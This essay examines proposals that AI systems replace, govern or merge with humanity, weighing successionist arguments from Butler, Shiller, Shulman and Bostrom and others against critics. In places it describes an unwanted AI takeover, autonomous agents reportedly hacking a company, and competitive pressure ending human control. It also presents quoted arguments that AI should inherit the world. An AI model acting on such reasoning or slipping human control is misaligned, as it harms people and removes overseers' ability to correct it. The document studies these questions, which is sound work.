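# Would handing the future to AI, or merging with it, be a failure of human values?

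## Three futures in dispute and the argument against them

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work, a level researchers call superintelligence. Most writing about that prospect is about how to keep such systems useful and safe, but a smaller debate is about what should happen to humanity once they exist. Some people think AI systems should replace humanity, even if humans die out. Others want humans to live on, governed by AI systems they can trust, and a third group hopes to merge humans with machines. Critics call all three futures a betrayal of human values, or a sign that those values have failed.

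### Replacement, handover and merger

Replacement is an outcome in which humans cease to exist and AI systems carry on in their place. This could happen without any killing if, for example, people simply stopped having children. Centuries from now, machines might be mining asteroids, running laboratories and sending probes to other stars, long after the last human died peacefully of old age. While reporting Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel met a researcher at a major AI company who was content with an ending of this kind. He reasoned that because AI systems learn from human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

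In a handover, humans survive and the people who arrange it intend them to benefit, but AI systems make the governing decisions. An example would be a country where people still marry and raise children, the hospitals are excellent and the taxes are fair, but AI systems write the laws, set the budget and command the army, and no parliament can overrule them. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at a big laboratory and expects roughly this. He told her that it was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and that it was much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die.

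Merger means humans continue by joining with machines. One route is a brain interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. Another is to replace the brain gradually with artificial parts. The most radical is uploading, which means copying a brain's working structure into software that then runs as a mind. A woman might get an implant at forty to keep up with the AI systems at her office, replace failing brain tissue with hardware at eighty, and at a hundred leave her body and continue as a program with her memories and name. Elon Musk has said he created the brain-chip company Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI.

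An unwanted takeover differs from all of these because AI systems seize control against everyone's wishes, including their makers'. Fear of losing control of AI grew in 2026 after autonomous agents built by OpenAI hacked the software company Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" A takeover could leave behind exactly the same Earth as a replacement that people had chosen, with machines at work and nothing conscious. But nobody would have wanted the takeover, and a bad outcome alone doesn't show that human values failed.

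Aligned AI has aims that match what the people it serves intend or would endorse. Any attractive handover presupposes alignment, because nobody could remove an AI ruler whose aims turned out to be wrong. But according to Samuel, successionists often think aligning AI with human values is a mistake, because they expect AI systems to become morally superior to humans.

Moral status is the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake. A car has none, but most people think a dog has some. People have long asked whether an AI system could have it, though academics were slow to take up the question. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener set aside cruelty to machines in 1960 because he did not think anyone would feel responsible for a machine's welfare. Four years later, the philosopher Hilary Putnam warned that the "civil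 rights of robots" might become a real problem sooner than people expected. The answer matters a great deal for replacement because, if the successors have no moral status, a world without humans or other animals might be one in which nothing matters to anyone.

### From Butler's letter to Musk's bootloader

The idea that machines might succeed humanity is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a young English sheep farmer named Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the pen name Cellarius. He proposed that machines evolve, as the pocket watch had from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that their usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for animals and plants. He then asked what would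 succeed humans as rulers of the Earth and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humans.

Butler imagined machine successors that would surpass people in character as well as strength, free of envy, greed and guilt. Humans would stand to them as the horse and the dog stand to humans, and would probably be better off, because the machines would treat them kindly. He expected kindness because machines would need people to feed them, mend them and above all build them, at least until they could reproduce unaided, an ability Butler thought people had every interest in giving them. That argument seems less reassuring now. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic, in the filing for its 2026 stock market debut, said its AI model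 Claude had written over 90% of the September contributions to the company's codebase. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also says he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely on its own.

Near the end, Butler changes direction and calls for "war to the death" on every machine, adding that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. The tone is mock-solemn, and he later developed the ideas in his satirical novel *Erewhon*, as The Press recalled when it looked back on *Darwin Among the Machines*. Even as a joke, the letter contains the hope of a morally better successor, a picture of comfortable life under machine rule, and a suspicion that the time for refusing has passed.

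The idea continued in fiction, notably in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots revolt against their makers. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec presented it hopefully, describing intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". The idea had reached the technology industry's leaders by 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "speciesist" for resisting rule by digital minds. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that urges the fastest possible development of AI and, in his words, "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen listed the movement's thinkers among his "patron saints".

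In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium for sympathisers at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now, and asked whether people should cling to the torch if AI could carry the flame further. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

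The guests Samuel spoke to afterwards held different views. Some were transhumanists, who want technology to improve the human species while keeping some version of it going. Others wanted descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist proposed that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select group of people to make it through, and for everyone else his merger would be hard to tell from replacement. Vox reports that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy, and Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe. Her evidence supports a narrower claim, because attending a symposium does not commit anyone to its theme. She also had to agree to name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot check who held which opinion or how many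 shared it.

A year later, on 5 October 2026, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup, passes control to it, and then has nothing more to do. Musk had long used the comparison as a warning. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now presented it as a kind of success, while still pointing to the risks of AI. The philosopher Émile Torres collected some of the replies in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it terrifying that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that humanity had been a bootloader for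 a successor species.

Musk does not say in that sentence what happens to the humans, and his other remarks are inconsistent. Earlier in the year, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive". Musk has also predicted for years that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors", which echoes Butler's comparison to dogs and implies that humans survive. On a 1 December podcast, covered in Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), he wished for a future in which humanity and AI both thrive. The October post is therefore good evidence that talk of succession has reached the top of the industry, but weak evidence of what Musk himself wants.

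### The quarrel over "successionism"

Journalists and critics mostly use one word, successionism, but they disagree on what it covers. Samuel applies it to people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would give it the world even if that meant human extinction. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* uses it for ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Including "inevitable" makes the definition much broader, because a person can think an outcome is inevitable without thinking it is good.

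Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among people who worry about AI safety, complains that critics use "successionism" for two opposed positions. True successionism, as he calls it, is the view that AI systems should take over, killing humans or trampling their interests, and he regards this as what AI safety exists to prevent. "Handoverism" is the view that humans should put their own interests first, and that aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds this second view plausible, has sketched five forms such a government could take, and objects to being grouped with people who would accept human extinction.

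Unlike Alexander, who thinks the word covers too much, Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that it covers too little. It applies to people who want newly built AI systems to displace humans, but not to those who want to transform humans into digital beings. Torres thinks the second group is far more common in Silicon Valley and just as dangerous to the human species. Torres's examples include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has written that people must merge with machines to survive, and Amodei, who has discussed uploaded minds as a way humanity might someday transcend its physical limits.

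The argument behind this has two steps. First people create or become posthumans, and then the posthumans replace everybody else. Many enthusiasts accept the first step and reject the second, a position that Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers it hopeless because posthumans would have no reason to keep unmodified humans, who would be useless to them and would consume resources they could use. This is a serious worry about where merger leads, but it goes too far as a description of what people want, since someone can hope for coexistence and be wrong about its chances without wishing for extinction. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out.

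Both complaints have force, and distinguishing outcomes from attitudes can accommodate both. Replacement, handover and merger are possible outcomes. Successionism is the attitude that replacement, or rule by AI however much it harms humans, would be good or right. On this definition, Alexander is not a successionist, though he is open to a handover. Torres's transhumanists are not successionists either, but they are still open to the objection that their merger might end in replacement.

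"Handoverism" soon became an accusation. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that executives at rival companies were objecting to the view, supposedly common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei said it was absurd to attribute such a view to him and that handing governance to AI was a terrible idea. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), believes the denial is consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. But he says it settles little, because he thinks no company trying to build superintelligence has a workable plan for keeping humans in charge of it.

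### The charge in four premises

Critics rarely set out their charge in steps. Most versions of it need something like the following.

1. There are human values, which people share already or could come to share on reflection.
2. Replacement, handover or merger would lose those values.
3. That loss would be humanity's own doing.
4. Values whose holders bring about their loss have failed.

If all four premises hold, then a humanity that took any of these paths would show that its values had failed. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject at least one premise, and the defenders of the three futures reject different ones.

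The first premise depends heavily on the words "on reflection", which refer to what people would still approve of after full information and careful thought. Torres asserts that practically all of the 8.3 billion people alive do not want digital beings to take over, but cites no survey to support the figure. Some enthusiasts reply that people would change their minds if they understood what was being offered. So Torres may be talking about people's present opinions, while these enthusiasts are talking about their considered ones. The section on surveys and experiments tests this premise.

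The second premise contains three claims, because each future threatens something different. Samuel argues against replacement that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves whatever their value from a cosmic point of view. Faggella would reply that consciousness is what deserves protection, and that it could survive replacement. The usual objection to handover is that humans would lose self-determination. Amodei's version is unusually strict, because he would reject rule by AI even if it made better decisions than democracy does, just as he would reject a competent autocrat. It is harder to say what would be lost in a merger. The uploaded woman keeps her memories, but philosophers have not settled whether she herself has survived. A reader could therefore accept the premise for one future and deny it for the other two. The sections on a world of AI minds,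 heirs, loyalty to humanity, government by AI and merging test the premise from different sides.

Premise three excludes a takeover that people did everything reasonable to prevent, but it is less clear what it includes. A decision by a few thousand engineers and investors would not be humanity's decision, and even they may never decide the matter. Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a lecture that OpenAI published as the author's own view, describes companies whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people can. Human managers only slow such a company down, so competition pushes them to give up control, and human primacy ends although no one proposed to end it. The section on choice discusses whether such an outcome counts as anybody's doing.

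Some cases are awkward for the fourth premise, though it can seem obviously true. A pacifist community that refuses to fight an invader may perish, and its pacifism with it, because its members acted on their values. One could say that those values failed because they did not survive, or that they succeeded because they guided conduct, which is all that values do. A successionist can apply the second reading to humanity and argue that if curiosity and care for other minds led people to build their own replacements, those values guided human conduct to the end. The section on the word "failure" examines which reading the critics need.

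## Whether a world of AI minds could be better than a human one

Samuel objects to replacement because value is always value to someone. A defender of replacement can agree and point out that conscious AI systems would be someone too. If an hour of happiness is equally good whoever has it, the world is just as good whether humans or AI systems have it. Philosophers call this kind of value impersonal.

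### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction once it can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human ones. He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so artificial beings could fall in love, write novels and see the beauty of a theorem. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects. Evolution shaped people to survive rather than to be happy, which is why they age, crave things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly. An artificial being could be wise, kind and permanently healthy.

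Shiller adds a moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause addresses an old puzzle about policies that change who is born. Large policies do this by affecting who meets whom and when they have children. A woman living in a ruined climate in 2150 can't complain that a better policy would have improved her life, because under that policy she would never have existed. Most people still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller starts from this shared judgment and argues that anyone who accepts a duty not to make the future much worse should also accept a duty to make it much better.

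Many readers will object that failing to help usually seems less bad than doing harm. Shiller replies that this distinction doesn't apply when each choice brings different people into existence. The choice can't make any particular future person better or worse off, so it is only a choice between better lives and worse ones. He also notes that nearly every large policy will do the far future some good and some harm, so counting only the harm would rule out almost all of them.

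The argument's other premises are that human lives fall well short of the best possible, that resources are finite, and that artificial beings could do more with the same land and energy. The conclusion is that humanity should make its descendants artificial. This doesn't depend on there being more of them, since the principle is about how well future generations live.

The extinction Shiller proposes would be voluntary and could be gradual. He rules out force and suicide, and would not bar anyone from having children. He argues that replacing itself would be "the good and decent thing for us to do", but doesn't claim that humanity would be wrong to refuse. Each generation might be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company.

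Shiller considers three objections. The first is that hardship gives human life its depth. He replies that designers could include whatever hardships make a life better, and that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. The second is that we could perfect humans through medicine instead. Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier, and says even perfected humans would need farmland and living space. The third is that humans add diversity to the world. He replies that artificial minds could differ from each other far more than people do, and that humanity could also keep a token number of humans in small communities. But that would no longer be replacement, because humans would still exist.

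Shiller's weakest point is the condition that humans would have to sacrifice little. He makes a fair case that the last humans could live comfortably, but most people also want their families, work or country to outlast them. Some philosophers argue that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew humanity was about to end. Artificial offspring might console some people, but others would refuse to take part. Since Shiller would let people go on having children, one determined community could keep the species alive indefinitely.

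Shiller's article has drawn little direct reply. In December 2024, PhilArchive listed only one work citing it, though such lists are often incomplete. In that work, *'Humanity'* (2024), Finneron-Burns argues that whether people should prevent human extinction often depends on what they mean by humanity, and that this depends on what they value about humans. If the word covered any being with the right kind of mind, Shiller's artificial descendants might count as human, and humanity would not have gone extinct.

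In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humanity as a whole has absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. They would consider an artificial successor only if something like climate change or an incurable virus pushed humanity to the brink of extinction. A commentary on their article, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, raises the concern that such a plan could make people too quick to accept a catastrophe they should be trying to prevent. It also discusses what a future of successors would be worth if they had no conscious experience.

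Shiller expects sceptics to raise the question of consciousness, and he calls it very reasonable to doubt that people could ever know whether they had created a mind. But he warns that this doubt does not answer the moral question. Someone who opposes replacement only because machines might feel nothing would have to support it if science showed that machines can feel.

### Minds that do more with less

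Shiller's argument depends on artificial lives being better than human ones, but he doesn't estimate by how much. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that the gap could be enormous. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 "utility monster", which gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think engineers may one day be able to build such a being.

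"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways digital minds could get more well-being from the same resources than humans do, and some are mundane. People can copy software as fast as they can supply the hardware, so a population of digital minds could multiply many times over within one human lifetime. Digital minds would not need food or housing. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there would be a strong case for giving scarce energy to the digital minds. They might also run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

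Some of the other ways depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, designers could weaken boredom and habituation, which dull most human pleasures. They might also create more intense pleasures than humans can feel. And they would not have to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution did this because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few moments in a fire but cannot gain as much from any single meal.

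If well-being is getting what one wants, a digital mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist would have well-being for billions of years. On this theory, the easiest way to create well-being is to build a mind that cares about almost nothing, which seems more a reason to doubt the theory than to build such a mind. Some philosophers instead think well-being consists of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Digital minds could also have more of these than any human could.

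*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A super-beneficiary is by definition an individual, whereas fast copying only makes digital minds numerous. The difference matters because people already accept that the needs of a million can outweigh the needs of ten. Many who would never give resources to Nozick's utility monster would find it hard to deny them to a large number of ordinary minds.

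Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem, because ordinary ideas about equal treatment are enough to create it. If a government paid everyone, including digital minds, an equal basic income to make up for jobs lost to AI, the digital minds could multiply until the payment was too small for a human to live on. If the government paid according to benefit instead, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human. Once digital minds were the majority, equal voting rights would give them control of taxes and property law.

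### What extinction would take away

Whether replacement is a loss depends partly on what makes extinction bad. Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as people distinguish dying from being dead, and sorts the possible views into three groups.

On equivalence views, which Torres broadly shares, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. An AI that killed everyone would cause the worst catastrophe possible. But the end of humanity would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children, even after an AI persuaded them with good arguments.

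On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what would never happen afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because killing the last 1% would also end humanity's whole future. On such views, even a peaceful, voluntary extinction could be a disaster. Different versions count different losses, including future happiness, unfinished science, art, and the memory of the dead.

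Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Most oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, thinks coming into existence is always a harm and wants people to stop having children.

The possibility of AI successors changes what all three views imply. On an equivalence view, Shiller's gentle replacement would not be bad, but someone who holds that view because only harm to somebody counts would see no reason to pursue replacement either. If human extinction would be the worst of disasters because of all the future happiness lost, and AI minds could supply far more happiness, then the further-loss argument recommends replacement. Benatar's argument, however, gives just as much reason not to create AI minds as not to create children. Shiller therefore has little in common with most pro-extinctionists, because he thinks the world would be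 better with AI minds in place of humans, not just without humans.

### Ten billion humans or a trillion AIs

To see what these views recommend, suppose the available resources could support either 10 billion humans with 50 units of lifetime well-being each, or 1 trillion AIs with 60 units each. A life at zero is no better than no life at all. Each AI is only slightly better off than each human, so most of the difference in total well-being comes from there being 100 times as many AIs.

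On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, no matter who has it. The human world contains 500 billion units of well-being and the AI world contains 60 trillion, so on this view replacement is 120 times as good.

The average view ranks outcomes by well-being per life, so it still favors replacement, though only by 60 to 50. This view also has strange results. Parfit objected that it makes the case for having children depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because if they were happy enough, even very good new lives would lower the average across history.

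On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Killing 10 billion people to make room for AIs would be worse for each person killed. But if the last generation lived well and had no children, then on a strict version of the view the result would not be worse, because it would be worse for nobody. It would not be better either, because the AIs would not have been deprived of anything if they had never existed.

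Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict version of this view would also mean that people today have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, which few can accept. A weaker version could count new lives but give extra weight to people who already exist. With these figures, however, a unit of human well-being would have to count more than 120 times as much as a unit of AI well-being for the human world to be better.

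Those three views are representative. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, imagines replacing one happy human with ten AIs, each with a hundred times as much well-being, and repeating the swap until no humans are left. On almost every theory that values only well-being, each swap is an improvement. This is true even of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst off, because ten new happy lives add more value than the loss of one human life removes. Of the existing theories Hong surveys, only strict person-affecting views avoid this conclusion, by treating the two worlds as incomparable.

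The comparison so far assumes that the AIs have experiences. If this is only probable, then on the total view we multiply the 60 trillion units by the probability and compare the result with 500 billion. Replacement has the higher expected value if the probability is above about 0.8%, so on this view even someone who was 98% sure that the machines would feel nothing should choose them. On the average view, the probability would have to be above 83%, assuming that an empty world scores zero, which is debatable.

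### Leaving humans 1%

Humans and AIs could also share the world. If humans kept 1% of the resources and AIs used the rest, with everything else as before, there would be 100 million humans and 990 billion AIs.

| World | Total well-being if the AIs are conscious | Average | Total if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.5 trillion | 50 | 0.5 trillion |
| Coexistence | 59.405 trillion | 59.999 | 0.005 trillion |
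| Replacement | 60 trillion | 60 | 0 |

Moving from the human world to coexistence multiplies total well-being by almost 119. Removing the humans then adds 1%. So even if every assumption about AI well-being is right, nearly all of the benefit comes from creating the AIs rather than from removing people.

Coexistence need not mean a small human population. If AI made the world a hundred times richer, 1% of that wealth would be as much as humanity has now. Shulman and Bostrom consider leaving humans only 0.01%. They estimate that this would be about 99.99% as good as full replacement on the total view, and could still be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

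However, this doesn't refute the total view on its own terms. A strict believer still prefers 60 trillion to 59.405 trillion, and replacement again overtakes coexistence once the probability that the AIs are conscious exceeds 0.8%. If that probability were 10%, replacement's expected value would be less than 1% higher than coexistence's, but it would have a 90% chance of leaving a world with no well-being. Accepting that gamble requires extreme confidence in expected totals. Anyone who gives even modest weight to another moral view has a reason to keep the humans.

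Hong tries to justify keeping humans by appealing only to well-being. On his theory, group prioritarianism, well-being matters more when it goes to a worse-off group. In his simplest version, the goodness of the world is the square root of the AIs' total well-being plus the square root of the humans' total. A square root rises more slowly as the total grows, so once the AIs' total is large enough, giving a small share of resources to humans does more good than giving it to AIs. If AIs are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, the best share for humans is about 0.1%. With the invented figures above, where AIs are 120 times as efficient, it is about 0.8%.

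But replacing the square root with a logarithm, which flattens out faster, would give humans half, and Hong has no independent way to choose between the two. The result also depends on treating humans and AIs as separate groups. If they all counted as one group, or if each individual counted as a group, the theory would again favour replacement. Hong concedes that the theory can also imply that adding one moderately happy royal to a tiny aristocracy is better than doubling the well-being of an immense population whose lives are barely worth living. He presents the theory as an incomplete framework, and at present it does more to show how hard the problem is than to solve it.

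Coexistence would also have to last. Digital minds that could make better use of the humans' 1% would always be tempted to take it, and they would be faster and more numerous than the people guarding it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting how fast digital minds reproduce. They argue that this need not be discrimination, because if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would surely limit human reproduction too. They also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, although they admit that it may be wrong to engineer someone's consent before she exists.

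### Whether anyone would be there

The main argument for expecting conscious machines is that brains seem to produce behaviour through what neurons do, and materials other than neurons might do the same things. Shiller draws a comparison with animals. People infer that dogs feel pain because dogs behave as people do when hurt, and because similar processes seem to cause the behaviour in both. People would have similar reasons to think that an artificial mind modelled on a brain was conscious.

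That argument is much weaker for today's chatbots. They learned to talk from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so a chatbot would probably describe feelings whether or not it had any. And the processes that produce its words are not much like those in a dog's brain or a human's. Greater ability wouldn't show that a system has feelings either, because it could outperform every human mathematician and still experience nothing.

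Theories of consciousness don't yet give a clear answer about whether AI systems could be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom note that many of the theories precise enough to apply to computers also seem to imply that some extremely simple systems are conscious. Either consciousness is far more common than most people think, or the theories leave something out. Hong calls it an open question whether AI systems can have well-being, but assumes for the sake of argument that they can.

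The industry was no closer to agreement. In 2025 Anthropic began a research programme on whether its models' welfare might matter, while Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, urged companies not to build systems that even seem conscious. In early 2026 Anthropic still described Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.

While this dispute continues, it would be hard to defend a probability of consciousness below 0.8%, at least for the more brain-like machines of the future. On the total view, that seems to favor replacement. But the threshold depends on how many AIs we imagine, and with a thousand times as many it would fall to 0.0008%. A defender of replacement can make almost any evidence about consciousness irrelevant by imagining enough AIs. That seems a good reason to distrust this way of deciding, since nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

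If an AI civilisation could last for millions of years, then waiting a few centuries to find out whether its members feel anything would hardly reduce the total value. So even someone who accepts the total view and the invented figures should want to know more before the last humans die.

The calculation also assumes that AIs would feel good if they felt anything. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead companies to erase digital minds as soon as newer versions came out, so huge numbers of them would die early. If conscious AIs were as likely to have a well-being of minus 60 as of 60, their expected well-being would be zero, and replacing humans with AIs would not be justified however likely the AIs were to be conscious.

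### Whether the sum makes sense

Even if the AIs were conscious and happy, it is not obvious how to count them. Two identical programs running at the same time might be two people or one, and Shulman and Bostrom leave that question open. If the trillion AIs were copies of 1,000 originals, and copies did not count separately, the AI world would contain 60,000 units, fewer than a small human town.

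It is also hard to say what makes one mind's 60 comparable with another's 50. In standard decision theory, numbers for someone's preferences show only how strongly she wants one thing compared with another. Doubling them all would not change her choices, so they can't show that an AI wants something more than a human does. One remedy is to give every agent's preferences equal weight, but that might give a thermostat the same say as a person. Another is to set the weights by what each party could get in a bargain, which comes close to letting the more powerful party decide. Comparing pleasure instead may not be easier. Hong points out that philosophers dispute even whether a mind that runs faster, and so lives more subjective years, has more well-being as a result.

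It may still be possible to compare a successor's well-being with a human's. People often compare one another's well-being, as when a nurse decides which patient needs pain relief first. They can do this because human bodies and behaviour are so alike, so the less a successor resembled a human, the less that experience would help.

If the sum does make sense, it may favour successors very different from the ones Shiller describes. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a larger mind, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few gigantic ones. Shulman and Bostrom observe that it would be a strange coincidence if minds of roughly human size were best. Simple programs in constant bliss might therefore be a better use of resources than the artificial novelists and lovers who make Shiller's proposal attractive. Anyone who finds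 that disappointing probably wants a successor to have more than well-being.

### The people already here

A violent replacement would wrong the people it killed, but the total view understates how badly. Suppose AIs killed all 10 billion humans halfway through their lives, and each lost 25 units. The combined loss would be 250 billion units, or about 0.4% of what the AI world would contain. A theory that counts the murder of everyone alive as a minor loss leaves out something important, most obviously that people have rights that a larger total does not cancel.

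Taking over by violence would also count against the successors. *unpicking extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that survivors who had killed everyone else would be murderers, and that it is hard to think of one's own murderer as a worthy successor. But its author sees nothing especially bad in humanity gradually changing into something else.

Without murdering anyone, AIs or their makers could still take people's land and income on the ground that digital minds would make better use of them. Many moral theories forbid this too. Under these theories, people may give away what they own, and doing so may even be admirable, but a greater benefit to someone else does not justify taking it from them.

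Shiller's version avoids both wrongs, since nobody dies early and nobody loses the right to have children. But a government that wanted the plan to succeed would be tempted to use taxes, propaganda or worse on families that refused, which would wrong them. If everyone really did agree, there would be no victims, so an opponent could no longer object on behalf of people living now. She would have to argue that the successors lacked something worth continuing, or that humans may put their own kind first.

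## What a successor must keep to count as an heir

An heir continues something that its predecessors had reason to want continued. If foxes moved into a deserted London, they would succeed the Londoners but would not be their heirs. Writers who take AI successors seriously disagree about what an heir must continue. Some would accept almost any mind that came out of human culture, while others think a successor missing a single human trait could leave the whole future worthless.

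### Descent from human culture

Hans Moravec set the loosest condition. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that people already pass on much of what matters, such as language, arithmetic and law, through culture rather than genes. He expected machines to take over this cultural inheritance completely and eventually leave humans behind, as children leave their ageing parents. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about the humans who made them.

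The "mind children" metaphor fits language models trained on human writing better than it fit anything that existed in 1988. The economist Robin Hanson returned to it in his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, arguing that people must leave their artificial descendants free to adapt to new worlds and choose what they will become. Most parents accept that their grandchildren will hold opinions they would dislike, and Hanson sees AI systems with strange values in much the same way.

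Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, appeals to evolution instead. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him asking whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone, given that humans themselves succeeded many predecessors. But this shows only that succession is common, and the Neanderthals had no reason to welcome being replaced.

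Descent from humanity is too easy a test for an heir. A laboratory-designed virus would be a product of human science, but nobody would call it humanity's heir if it killed everyone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in his essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an analysis of it, lists among the essay's main claims that powerful corporations are a better comparison for AI than children. Optimists imagine automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange art. Christiano found it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo maximising profit, or some meaningless remnant of profit, long after its last customer had died.

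It is also unclear whose heirs the successors would be. If a few companies in California built them, a farmer whose language barely appears online might see no more of herself in them than in another family's grandchildren.

*Why I am not a successionist* rejects replacement but would accept extremely gradual change in which each generation endorses the next, much as humans evolved from apes without anyone being replaced at a particular moment. This standard requires consent as well as parentage, but consent at every step can't guarantee a good result. If each generation kept 99.9% of what its parents cared about and approved of the change, only about 37% of the original values would remain after a thousand generations.

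### Somebody there to benefit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined "a Disneyland without children", a civilisation richer and more intricate than anything on Earth today, but with no conscious beings to enjoy what its factories, markets and laboratories produce.

Competition could produce such a place without anyone wanting it. Suppose a firm employs a digital accountant who is conscious and has a personality. A rival buys calculation, checking and negotiation from three specialised programs, each better at its task than a whole mind would be. The firm must do the same or lose its customers. If every firm does this for every job, whole minds disappear from the economy, and consciousness may disappear with them. Bostrom offered this as an extreme possibility rather than a forecast.

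The astronomer Martin Rees seems to treat consciousness as what decides whether a successor counts as an heir. *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Dan Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, presents him as seeing humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. On this view, the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future rather than losing our species.

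Nobody knows whether consciousness would survive unless something deliberately preserved it. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander hopes that consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, because then anything clever enough to outcompete humans would be conscious too. But he notes that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, and that existing AI systems have nothing like them. *Losing the Future*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, argues against counting on luck. Neurons are not the fastest possible computers, and blood does not carry as much oxygen as a fluid could. A mind that redesigned itself for efficiency would therefore have little reason to keep the human way of doing things, and consciousness would probably last only if something wanted to keep it.

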